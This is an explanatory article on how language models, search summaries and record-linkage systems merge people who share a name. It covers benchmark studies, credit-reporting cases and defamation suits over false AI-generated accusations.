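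The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the remaining answers. The lexical one mattered more when the answer came at the end of its clause, and the reflexive one when it came at the beginning. Answers that matched none of the three mechanisms tended to come from clauses near the one indicated by position. If the copied state indicated the ninth clause, for example, the model might answer from the eighth or tenth.

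Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score Y that the model gives to the candidate answer in clause i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = l] + w_ref · 1[i = r]

Position, key and pointer indicate clauses p, l and r respectively, and each w is the weight of one mechanism. N is a bell curve centred on clause p, and its width σ is greatest for clauses in the middle of the list. The term 1[i = l] equals 1 for clause l and 0 for all others. Position therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring clauses, while the key and the pointer each raise the score of only one.

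With weights fitted to the smallest Gemma model, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. Assuming the model always answers from clause p gave a similarity of 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every clause as equally likely.

The swap forces the three mechanisms to disagree, which they don't do in a normal prompt, so these results are not error rates. In one test without a swap, accuracy was 98%. When the researchers made two of the mechanisms point to the same clause, the model consistently answered from it. The neighbouring answers show what can happen when position has little support from the other mechanisms. In another test, the key or the pointer referred to a word that was missing from the prompt. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated clause.

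Real documents also contain a lot of text between the relevant facts, so the team inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses. The pattern held at first, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal blurred further. At 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. In a separate test, the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list and found that the number of entities mattered more than the length of the text.

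### Two people with one name

Every name in these lists was different. But if a prompt contains two women named Ellen Marsh, a search for that name matches two clauses. The model may still avoid an error, because its internal state for a name also reflects the surrounding words. The state for "Ellen Marsh" in an article about a hospital ward could differ from the state for the same name in a court report.

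Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well models' internal states separate entities. They gave five models sentences from a dataset that labels which entity each name refers to, and recorded the internal state at each name. They entered each sentence twice and used the second occurrence, so that the model had already read the whole context. They then scored how well the states for each entity formed a separate cluster, with 1 meaning complete separation.

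For names with more than one possible meaning, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 across different degrees of ambiguity. The meanings separate as the text passes through the layers. In Llama 2 7B, the internal representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by the eighth layer.

To get these scores, the researchers reduced each state to 20 numbers, using the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The scores therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers. To test whether the model uses it more directly, the researchers inserted the state for a name into a question asking Llama 2 13B which of two entities the name meant. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to answer better for entities with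 better-separated states, but the correlation was only about 0.18.

The models are old, and the data favour well-known entities because Sakata and colleagues left out any with fewer than five mentions. They also point out that the test can't detect confusion between two people if one is missing from the data. A private individual like the nurse would probably be missing, so it is unclear how well a model tells her apart from the bookkeeper, especially if the passage about her contains few distinguishing details.

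### From test sentences to real reports

Blurred binding could explain how a model reading a trial report mistakes a witness for the defendant. The report might mention the nurse, her colleague, a prosecutor and a judge in successive sentences, often as "she" or "the accused". A pronoun is a poor identifier because it fits several people. If the model then relies on an imprecise signal for position, it could attach the colleague's conviction to the nurse in the neighbouring sentence.

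The link between binding failures and role swaps in real documents is an inference, because neither study traced such a swap back to a binding failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' findings held when they varied the phrasing of their clauses, but each clause still stated one simple relation between entities that appeared only once in the list. In a trial report, the same people appear many times in different roles, and some statements are only allegations. Binding within the prompt also cannot explain a role swap when the model had no document to read, which matters for the role swaps that have led to lawsuits.

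### How fact-by-fact checking misses a merger

A model can keep two people apart internally and still merge them in its answer. The clearest demonstration is Chiang and Lee's 2024 work on biographies. They built a collection called AmbigBio from 500 ambiguous names on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belongs to 4.6 entities on average.

For each name, a search step fetched five passages of about 100 words from Wikipedia. The model then had to write a biography with citations, using only these passages. On average, the passages described 2.2 different people with that name. The model also received the article titles, some of which identified the person, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so it often had enough information to tell the people apart.

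For a text y, the formula for FActScore, the measure that gave the false Dick Hanley biography 100%, is:

FS(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a is supported by C]

A is the set of atomic facts (single claims) in the text, |A| is the number of them, and C is the source, here all of Wikipedia. The sum counts the facts a that Wikipedia supports. Because C includes every namesake's page, a fact counts as correct if it is true of anyone with that name.

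Chiang and Lee changed this in D-FActScore (the D is for "disambiguation"):

D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[a is supported by Cᵢ]

The facts now come in groups, A₁, A₂ and so on. Two facts belong in the same group if a reader who knows nothing else would think they concern the same person. Each group i has a source Cᵢ, the page of the person who best matches that group. The inner sum counts how many of a group's facts its page supports, and the outer sum adds these counts across all the groups.

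One model's biography of John Hemming combines the lives of three people. It begins with a historian and explorer of that name, born in 1935, who wrote about the Incas. It then says that Hemming went to Clapham Grammar School and took a degree that included nuclear physics at Magdalen College, Oxford. In Wikipedia, the school and the degree belong to two other people.

Wikipedia supports every statement, so the FActScore is 100%. For D-FActScore, all the facts go into a single group because the text reads as one man's life. The historian is the best match, so a grader checks every fact against his page alone. The facts about the school and the degree fail, so the D-FActScore is 71%, the share of facts that are true of the historian.

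D-FActScore does not penalise a text for covering several people. Another biography described Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and then introduced a second Joseph F. Smith as a politician from Pennsylvania. A reader could tell them apart, so the facts formed two groups, and the biography scored 87% on both measures.

Human graders scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

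| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Separate biographies per text | People per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's texts drew on 1.7 people on average but nearly always read as the life of one person. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so each sentence was accurate, while Tulu copied less but separated the people better. A developer who chose between the two by FActScore would have picked the model that merged people more.

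In an automatic version of the test on all 500 names, Llama 2 70B did little better than the 13B model, scoring 86.4% on D-FActScore against 86.0%. The larger model included more people but still failed to separate them. Fame had little influence on which person a model chose. When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages, it picked the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of cases.

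Fact-by-fact checking fails only on certain errors. If a model turns the nurse from a witness into the defendant, the claim "Ellen Marsh was the defendant" is false of every Ellen Marsh in the source, and FActScore can catch it. A merged account passes because each claim, taken alone, is true of somebody with that name. Fact-by-fact checking can also miss false connections between true facts, as in Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence that explains Tokyo's population by the height of Mount Fuji.

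D-FActScore has gaps too. It gives every fact equal weight, so a biography of the nurse with 19 correct facts and the bookkeeper's conviction would still score 95%. It also doesn't check whether the biography is about the person the user meant. If the daughter asks about the nurse and receives an accurate biography of the bookkeeper, the score is 100%. The second gap didn't matter for AmbigBio, where the prompt gave only a name and any person with that name was a valid subject.

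### Why correct citations do not help

Each sentence in the Hemming biography, as in the Hanley one, could cite a genuine page that supports it. The sentence about the Incas could cite the historian's page, and the one about the Oxford degree could cite a politician's. To discover the error, a reader would have to compare the two pages and notice, for instance, that the birth dates differ.

Citation recall, the standard measure of citation quality, doesn't include this comparison. It is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and that the cited passages support. Because it scores each sentence separately, a merged biography can score 100%. Chiang and Lee argue this from the definition. The models they tested cited poorly, with recall between 55% and 73%, so their results include no merged biography with near-perfect citations. The argument is still sound, and it matters more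 as models get better at citing.

Citations would be more informative if they identified the person as well as the page. If one claim cited "John Hemming (historian)" and another cited "John Hemming (politician)", readers could at least see the mismatch. Wikipedia titles often include such labels, but many web pages about private individuals don't.

### Questions about a shared name

Two other tests from 2024 used short questions instead of biographies. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions about ambiguous names, covering 102,624 entities. Each question comes with pages about several entities that share a name. One question, about the state where Judge Day was born, comes with pages about three judges, from Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island.

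The researchers sorted answers into five types:

- A complete answer gives every judge's full name with his state.
- A partial answer does this for only some of them.
- An ambiguous answer says that Judge Day was born in Ohio, without saying which Judge Day.
- A merged answer gives several states as if they belonged to one Judge Day.
- In the remaining type, the model gives no answer.

When Llama 2 7B had to give Senator Grundy's dates of service, it merged Felix Grundy with Joseph R. Grundy. It described a senator who served from 1929 to 1930 and "again" from 1829 to 1838. Those dates make the error obvious, but merging two senators from the same decade would produce a believable career.

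The table shows how often five models gave complete and merged answers, first with no examples in the prompt and then with two examples of a complete answer.

| Model | Complete, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, no examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
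| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 12.8% |

About a fifth of answers were merged when the prompt had no examples, and only GPT-4 improved much when given examples. The rates are approximate because a program classified the answers by matching words. Its classifications agreed well with a human grader's, but it also counted answers as merged if they named one entity properly and left another unnamed. Some of these answers would confuse a reader less than the Grundy one.

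The models did much better with only one page in the prompt, so the difficulty came from having several. When Lee and colleagues also tried a real search step, the five pages it returned included only 1.2 of the intended ones on average. A model may then have no sign that a second person exists. A search can also return the wrong document altogether, for example when two scientific methods share a name. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) supplies 1,400 test items for this case.

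The WhoQA test in *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) has 5,152 similar questions, such as what George Washington's occupation was. The passages for that question covered the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. WhoQA counts a response as correct only if it includes the answer from every passage, an average of 3.25 different answers per question.

When given one passage at a time, 11 models had accuracies between 91.8% and 98.2%. When given all the passages together, their accuracies ranged from 9.9% for Qwen1.5 14B to 83.8% for Llama 3 70B. Adding worked examples and a warning about the conflict raised Qwen's accuracy to 51.9% but barely changed Llama's, because Llama already tried to list every answer. Since the researchers added the warning and the examples together, the test doesn't show which of them helped.

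Wrong answers in WhoQA often don't merge different people. Qwen1.5 72B tended to give one person's details and leave out the others. GPT-3.5 often replied that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. That counts as an error in the test, but it would be a good reply to the daughter's question about Ellen Marsh.

Pham and colleagues also conclude that models are less likely to notice a conflict when there are fewer conflicting answers. If so, two namesakes would be riskier than six. Their evidence is mixed. Without the warning, six of the 11 models did better on questions with more than four answers than on those with fewer, but four did worse.

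### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in these three tests are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current assistants perform. No published study appears to have measured how often models from 2025 or 2026 merge namesakes when they write from retrieved pages.

The nearest substitute is *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, in which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 AmbigDocs questions to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to point out that several entities shared a name and cover each of them. The researchers used two other measures instead of sorting the answers into Lee and colleagues' types.

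The first, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the pages support. GPT-5 scored 81.8%, Claude 83.8% and Gemini 92.2%. The second, balance, measures how evenly the answer draws on the pages. For each page, the researchers calculated how much including it raised the probability of the answer, averaged over combinations of the other pages. A score of 0 means every page contributed equally, and 100 means only one contributed. GPT-5 scored 26.1, Claude 24.3 and Gemini 20.5, compared with 41.5 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

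Neither measure detects a merger. Suppose an answer combines two women named Ellen Marsh, saying that she worked as a nurse in Leeds and as a bookkeeper in Bristol. The pages support each claim, so faithfulness is perfect, and both pages contribute, so the balance is good. The unsupported claims that lower the faithfulness scores could be inventions or facts from the model's weights. The results therefore can't show whether newer models merge people less often than the models of 2024 did.

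They do show that a model can rely too heavily on the first page it is given. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, that page accounted for 69% of the total contribution, where equal use of three pages would give each about 33%. Whichever page came first still had an advantage when the pages were shuffled. A model with this bias would tend to leave out the second Ellen Marsh rather than merge the two women. But if the bookkeeper's page came first, the daughter could receive an answer mostly about the wrong woman.

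Yang and colleagues also found that Llama's internal states differed between prompts with conflicting pages and prompts with consistent ones. For ambiguous names, the difference appeared in early layers. As in Sakata and colleagues' tests, the model's internal states seem to contain a distinction that its answers don't fully reflect.

Other work on recent models is more encouraging, but it used easier or different tasks. The models in Scientist QA did well when the prompt included both profiles, but the scientists had different names, and the models only had to choose between them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models can tell which records from the Mongol world refer to the same historical person. Even with the names removed, the surrounding passages often held most of the information needed. Performance fell sharply across model families when the researchers reassigned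 passages to other people, so models do use context to decide identity, though the task was matching rather than writing.

Some developers add a check before the model writes anything. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests whether search agents ask the user for help when results fit several entities. One version of its instructions tells the agent to consider, before each step, whether the results have identified a single entity. *mimeo* (2026) describes a system that collects a named expert's public work and turns it into instructions for an AI agent. To avoid silently combining, say, an economist with a basketball coach, the system first runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or an unattended run stops until someone specifies who is meant. A single search could still miss a second person with the same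 name if all the top results are about a more famous one.

An early check matters most when later steps build on the result. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars, starting from profile pages such as a university homepage or a Google Scholar entry. If one of those profiles belongs to a namesake, the error carries over into the publications, grants and summaries. D-FActScore would be hard to apply to such a dossier because it needs a source already divided by person, such as Wikipedia, which has a separate page for each. Chiang and Lee note that for a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia page, a checker would first have to work out which LinkedIn profile and which list of papers belong to the same person.

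## Deciding whether two records concern the same person

Matching a student's profile to the right list of papers is an example of record linkage, which means deciding whether two records concern the same person or thing. Credit agencies, background-check companies, banks and hospitals do this in bulk, mostly with conventional software.

### What a shared name is worth

Suppose one person in 100,000 is named Ellen Marsh. A country of 40 million people then has about 400 Ellen Marshes. If a court record gives only the name, and each of the 400 is equally likely to be its subject, the probability that it concerns the nurse is 1/400, or 0.25%. An employer who rejected her because of the record would almost certainly be rejecting her for something another woman did. The match feels convincing because the name narrows the field from 40 million people to 400.

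The number of people the records could refer to matters as much as the name. A hospital with 2,000 employees is unlikely to have two named Ellen Marsh, so the name would be nearly enough to show that two of its staff records concern the same person.

*Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites a court's figure of more than 125,000 people called David Smith in the United States. It also cites census data showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The patterns for Asian and Black Americans are similar to the Hispanic one. Matching by name alone is therefore likely to produce more false links for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, even if the software has no information about ethnicity.

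A date of birth rules out most namesakes. If the birth dates of people named Ellen Marsh are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days, the expected number of others who share the nurse's date is 399/22,000, or 0.018. A record with her name and date of birth then has about a 98% chance of being hers. The same two details work badly for a David Smith, because on average five or six of his 125,000 namesakes would share his date of birth.

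### Scoring a pair of records

In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter showed how to combine such details into a single score. Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records concern the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their surnames and make typing errors.
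- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records concern two different people. It is higher for common values, so "Smith" has a higher u than "Marsh".

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that differs adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. With invented but plausible values for m, and a town that holds one in 200 of the population, the weights are:

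| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.95 | 1/100,000 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 1/22,000 | +14.4 | −4.3 |
| Town | 0.85 | 1/200 | +7.4 | −2.7 |

Because the logarithms are to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records concern the same person. If any of 40 million people could be the subject of the court record, the odds that it is the nurse are about 1 to 40 million before anyone compares the fields. The score has to reach log₂(40,000,000), or about 25.3, to make the odds even.

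| Result of the comparison | Score | Odds of a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees, other fields missing | 16.5 | 1 to 420 |
| Name and town agree, date of birth missing | 23.9 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Name and date of birth agree, town missing | 30.9 | 50 to 1 |
| All three agree | 38.3 | 8,400 to 1 |
| Name agrees, date of birth and town differ | 9.5 | 1 to 56,000 |

The last row describes the nurse and the bookkeeper. Their score is positive because the shared name outweighs both disagreements, so a system that accepted any positive score would link them.

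Fellegi and Sunter instead set two thresholds. The system links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. With thresholds of 32 and 22, it would link the pair that agrees on all three fields and reject the pair with only a name. The clerk would review the other two partial matches, perhaps by asking for a middle name. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, if the probabilities are right, no other rule leaves fewer pairs to review for given limits on false links and missed links.

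### Fields that overlap

Adding up the weights assumes that the fields are independent, so that two different people who share a name are no more likely than any other two people to share a town. Surnames often break this assumption because families stay in one area. Suppose 1 in 20 of the country's Ellen Marshes lives in Leeds, compared with 1 in 200 of the whole population. Agreement on Leeds is then worth log₂(0.85 × 20), or 4.1 points, for people with that name, rather than the 7.4 in the table. The odds for a match on name and town fall from 1:2.5 to about 1:25. An analyst can fix this by estimating u for the name and town together, but data on the combination is harder to get.

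Twins are an extreme case because they nearly always share a date of birth. A matching date is strong evidence that two records don't belong to two strangers, but it can't show which twin a record concerns. insideARM reports a dispute from North Dakota, where Austin Fraase applied for a job with the Fargo Parks District and a background-check company searched the state courts' website for his name and date of birth. The company returned a speeding conviction that allegedly belonged to his twin brother, Aaron.

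### TransUnion and the terrorist list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law and agreed a price for a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman then refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court described an extra service sold by TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies. The service's software compared only people's first and last names with the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the person's credit report.

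According to the alert on Ramirez's report, the name entered matched a name in the Treasury's database. The salesman took the matching name to mean that Ramirez himself was in the database. SCOTUSblog reports that TransUnion sent Ramirez letters describing his name as a potential match for two names on the list. If those names belonged to two people, at least one of the matches was false.

Screening against a list like this one produces mostly false alerts even when names are fairly rare. Suppose one of the 400 Ellen Marshes is on the list and all 400 apply for car loans. The software flags all 400, and only one alert is correct. If the listed woman never applies, the other 399 still trigger alerts, all of them false.

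In an earlier case, *Cortez v. Trans Union*, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that TransUnion's name-only matching broke the law. The CFPB notes that TransUnion's own files in that case contained information showing that the alert concerned someone else. TransUnion could have compared one more field with little extra work.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that a jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court then held that only 1,853 of them could sue over the inaccurate files, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses. It found no concrete harm to the other 6,332. The ruling decided who can sue in federal court and did not endorse matching by name. But it means a false link in someone's file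 may not give them a federal claim for damages until the agency shares it.

### The US rule on name-only matching

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Mistaken identity was one reason for the law. When Senator William Proxmire introduced an early version in 1968, he gave the example of a deserving person refused credit because of what someone with the same name had done.

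In its 2021 opinion, the CFPB concluded that an agency violates this requirement if it matches records by name alone, and warned that adding another field may not be enough. In 2019, it had settled a case against a background-check company that linked criminal records using a name plus either a date of birth or an address. The David Smith figures show why matching on two fields can fail.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with the other documents counted in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB will not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviews them, and the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". In the notice, the CFPB gives the same general reasons for all of them, such as reducing the burden on companies, and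 does not argue that matching by name is accurate. A statement from the Senate Banking Committee describes a resolution by Senator Raphael Warnock that would restore the opinion.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or the court decisions that apply it, so an agency that matches by name alone can still lose a lawsuit. However, the regulator is now less likely to bring one.

A newer ruling suggests that a court may accept a match based on little more than a name. In June 2026, a federal appeals court decided the Fraase case in favour of the background-check company. Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable to search an official court website by full name and date of birth, even though two successive reports included the twin's ticket. The legal test is whether the procedure was reasonable, so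 a company can meet it even when it links a record to the wrong person.

Stricter matching protects people from a namesake's debts, but it also hides some real debts from lenders. After a settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general, the three big credit agencies agreed that from July 2017 public records in their reports must include a name, an address and a Social Security number or date of birth. By April 2018, they had stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens altogether.

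### Language models on sanctions lists

Banks usually screen customers against sanctions lists with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are to catch spelling variants. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compared several such algorithms with four families of language models on names and addresses. Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matcher and detected 11% more true matches. If the fuzzy matcher raised 1,000 false alerts and caught 80 of 100 listed names, a language model with these gains would raise about 80 false alerts and catch about 89 names.

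Smaller models did about as well as larger ones from the same families. Allen and Hatfield still expect cost and delay to limit language models to part of the work in fast payments, after cheaper methods have done the first screening. The models could have a wider role in slower processes such as opening an account.

This is a large improvement in judging whether two names and addresses are versions of each other. It would help less with a customer like Ramirez, whose first and last names matched a listed person's. If the address is missing or out of date, a model that is better at matching names still can't tell two namesakes apart.

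OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in finding entries on separate watchlists that refer to the same person or company. Conventional software first proposes pairs supported by enough structured evidence. One language model then decides, as an analyst would, whether the entries match, and a second acts as a senior reviewer, looking for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, a person reviews the pair. Fellegi and Sunter's method also sends some pairs to human review, but it selects those whose scores fall between two thresholds. The two-model check works only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

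### Same name, different person

The Mongol-history test in *When Names Cross Scripts* includes five pairs of records in which two different people have exactly the same name, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, five models got none of the 25 decisions right. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra, Luna and Sol), Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

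That result looks worse than it was because the scoring counted "ambiguous" answers as failures. Luna, Sol and Gemini made no wrong identifications across all 316 name-only questions in the main test, so they must have answered "ambiguous" for all five pairs of namesakes. Terra made only four wrong identifications in total, so it must have answered "ambiguous" for at least one pair. Qwen never answered "ambiguous", so it merged all five pairs. At least 16 of the 25 failures were therefore "ambiguous" answers, which is the right response when two identical names are the only evidence.

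When the researchers added short descriptions of each person's family, office and period, drawn from the historical sources, the models got 24 of the 25 decisions right and answered "ambiguous" on the other. On the full set of 108 questions with such evidence, the four larger models scored 99% or 100% and Qwen scored 88%.

All 13 of Qwen's errors on that set were false merges. It had correctly separated ten of those pairs when it saw the descriptions without the names, so adding the names made it merge them. In four cases, Qwen noted conflicting details in its written explanation, such as different roles or dates, but still answered "same". Qwen's overall drop from 94% without names to 88% with them is not statistically significant. Still, the one-sided errors suggest that a weaker matcher could do better if it compared the other evidence before seeing the names.

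The test gave models better evidence than most real records contain. The researchers included a pair only if they could find sources for both sides, and they wrote the descriptions to be relevant to identity. A bank comparing a customer with a one-line watchlist entry may have no such description, in which case even the best model in the test would have to guess or decline to answer.

### When two models agree on the wrong person

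Extra evidence can also mislead. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, built a database of transport researchers and looked for authors who appeared under two identities. Choi found 372 doubtful pairs that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Choi gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet each pair's names, journals, sample paper titles and shared co-authors, along with whether each author had an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers.

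The two models gave the same verdict on only 42% of the pairs. Sonnet answered "same" 154 times and Haiku 42 times. Both were at least 80% confident of a match for only seven pairs. Choi checked these by hand and confirmed six, including "Kent Johnson" and "Kent A. Johnson". The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people with clearly different Korean given names. According to Choi, both models gave too much weight to the collaborators the two shared in the same research lab.

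Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the failure is consistent with overlap between the fields. People in one lab tend to share co-authors, journals and topics, so a matcher that counts each as separate evidence will be too confident. Choi had also selected only pairs with shared co-authors, so sharing co-authors could not distinguish true matches from false ones. Haiku and Sonnet come from one developer and read the same misleading evidence, so their agreement was also weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been. OpenSanctions' instruction to look for reasons against a match may help, but it would not remove a blind spot that both models share.

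False links also make later matching harder. Choi found that the main record for "Long Chen" in OpenAlex, the open catalogue behind the database, already combined several researchers, with more than 490 works from over 120 institutions. A record that broad will share details with almost any other researcher of that name. Choi kept a second "Long Chen" record separate because merging it would have made the confusion worse.

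### Searching for a face

Face search compares one photograph with a large gallery, so false matches add up as they do with shared names. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, searching 40 million photographs will return about 40 false matches, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him, and a security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor's choice was weak extra evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Police held him for about 30 hours, and the case was later dropped. Under a settlement that the American Civil Liberties Union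 announced in 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

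## False accusations and legal liability

Police arrested Robert Williams because they trusted a wrong match. When a search engine or chatbot makes a false statement about someone because of a wrong match, any reader can act on it, and that person may be the last to find out. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google was describing him as a sex offender. He found out because the hosts of his next concert had cancelled it.

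### The fiddler and the man from Newfoundland

The description appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates with a language model and shows alongside ordinary search results. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the Overview falsely described MacIsaac as having been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and as being on the national sex offender registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had planned the concert for 19 December but cancelled it after community members saw the Overview and complained. The First Nation later apologised publicly for acting on incorrect information.

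The second person was a Newfoundland man with the same surname. MacIsaac said the false content came from online articles about that man, and Google's own product supports this. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reported that a search for the other man's offences now returns a warning that they have been wrongly linked to the musician. The two men share only a surname, but news reports usually give the full name once and the surname after that, so a chunk from the middle of an article may not contain a first name. This is a plausible cause of the error, though nobody has confirmed it.

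MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable for the Overview's statements, for their foreseeable repetition by others and for the product's defective design. He told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by CKOM, that he had feared for his safety when he next went on stage. In December, MacIsaac said that Google had apologised, but he stated in his claim that it had not.

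Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that a notice filed on 29 July ended the suit without a stated reason. The court therefore never ruled on the allegations about Google's responsibility, although the cancelled concert and the First Nation's apology are on record.

### Accused of other people's crimes

Google probably confused James Keene, who is suing it for defamation, with Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene was in prison for a drug offence when the FBI offered him early release if he could get Hall to talk, a story told in the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google stated in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He also alleges that an AI Overview placed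 him in Butner, North Carolina, in June 2026.

Hall was sentenced to life without parole and has served the sentence at Butner. No court has found that the statements came from accounts of Hall, but the sentence and the prison both match his, and such a specific match is unlikely to be chance. The murders fit him less well, because his life sentence is for kidnapping. Keene also objects to Overviews that called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "kingpin". Those descriptions can't come from accounts of Hall and look more like distortions of Keene's own record, so a single lawsuit can involve both conflation and other kinds of error.

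Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his complaint and $250 million later in it, without explaining the difference. Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, but his claims remain allegations.

Two earlier cases in which chatbots confused people's roles in crimes are easier to trace, but neither produced a judgment. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed bribery at a banknote-printing company where he once worked. In 2023, ChatGPT described him to users as having gone to prison for the bribery, although other people had faced the charges. Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice, and he dropped the matter the following year. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials around Tübingen for years. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot presented him as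 the offender in cases he had covered, including child abuse. The system probably connected him to the crimes because his name appeared above the reports. Local prosecutors declined to act because no human had written the statements.

*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in Maryland in 2023, is the clearest case of an AI system merging two people with similar names. Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued over an AI summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The summary described his career correctly, then added that "Battle" had been sentenced to eighteen years in prison for conspiring to wage war on the United States. The man convicted was Jeffrey Leon Battle, one of a group from Portland, Oregon, who had tried to join the Taliban. The summary linked the two men's lives with the word "However", which made the conviction look like the veteran's downfall. In 2024,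 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so this case set no precedent on liability either.

### Companies with someone else's record

AI models also make false claims about companies, which can often calculate their losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that a Google AI Overview named it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued a group of solar lenders. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the false report. Google moved the case to federal court but missed a deadline, and the federal court sent it back to the state courts. Reason's *Large Libel Models* lists the decision.

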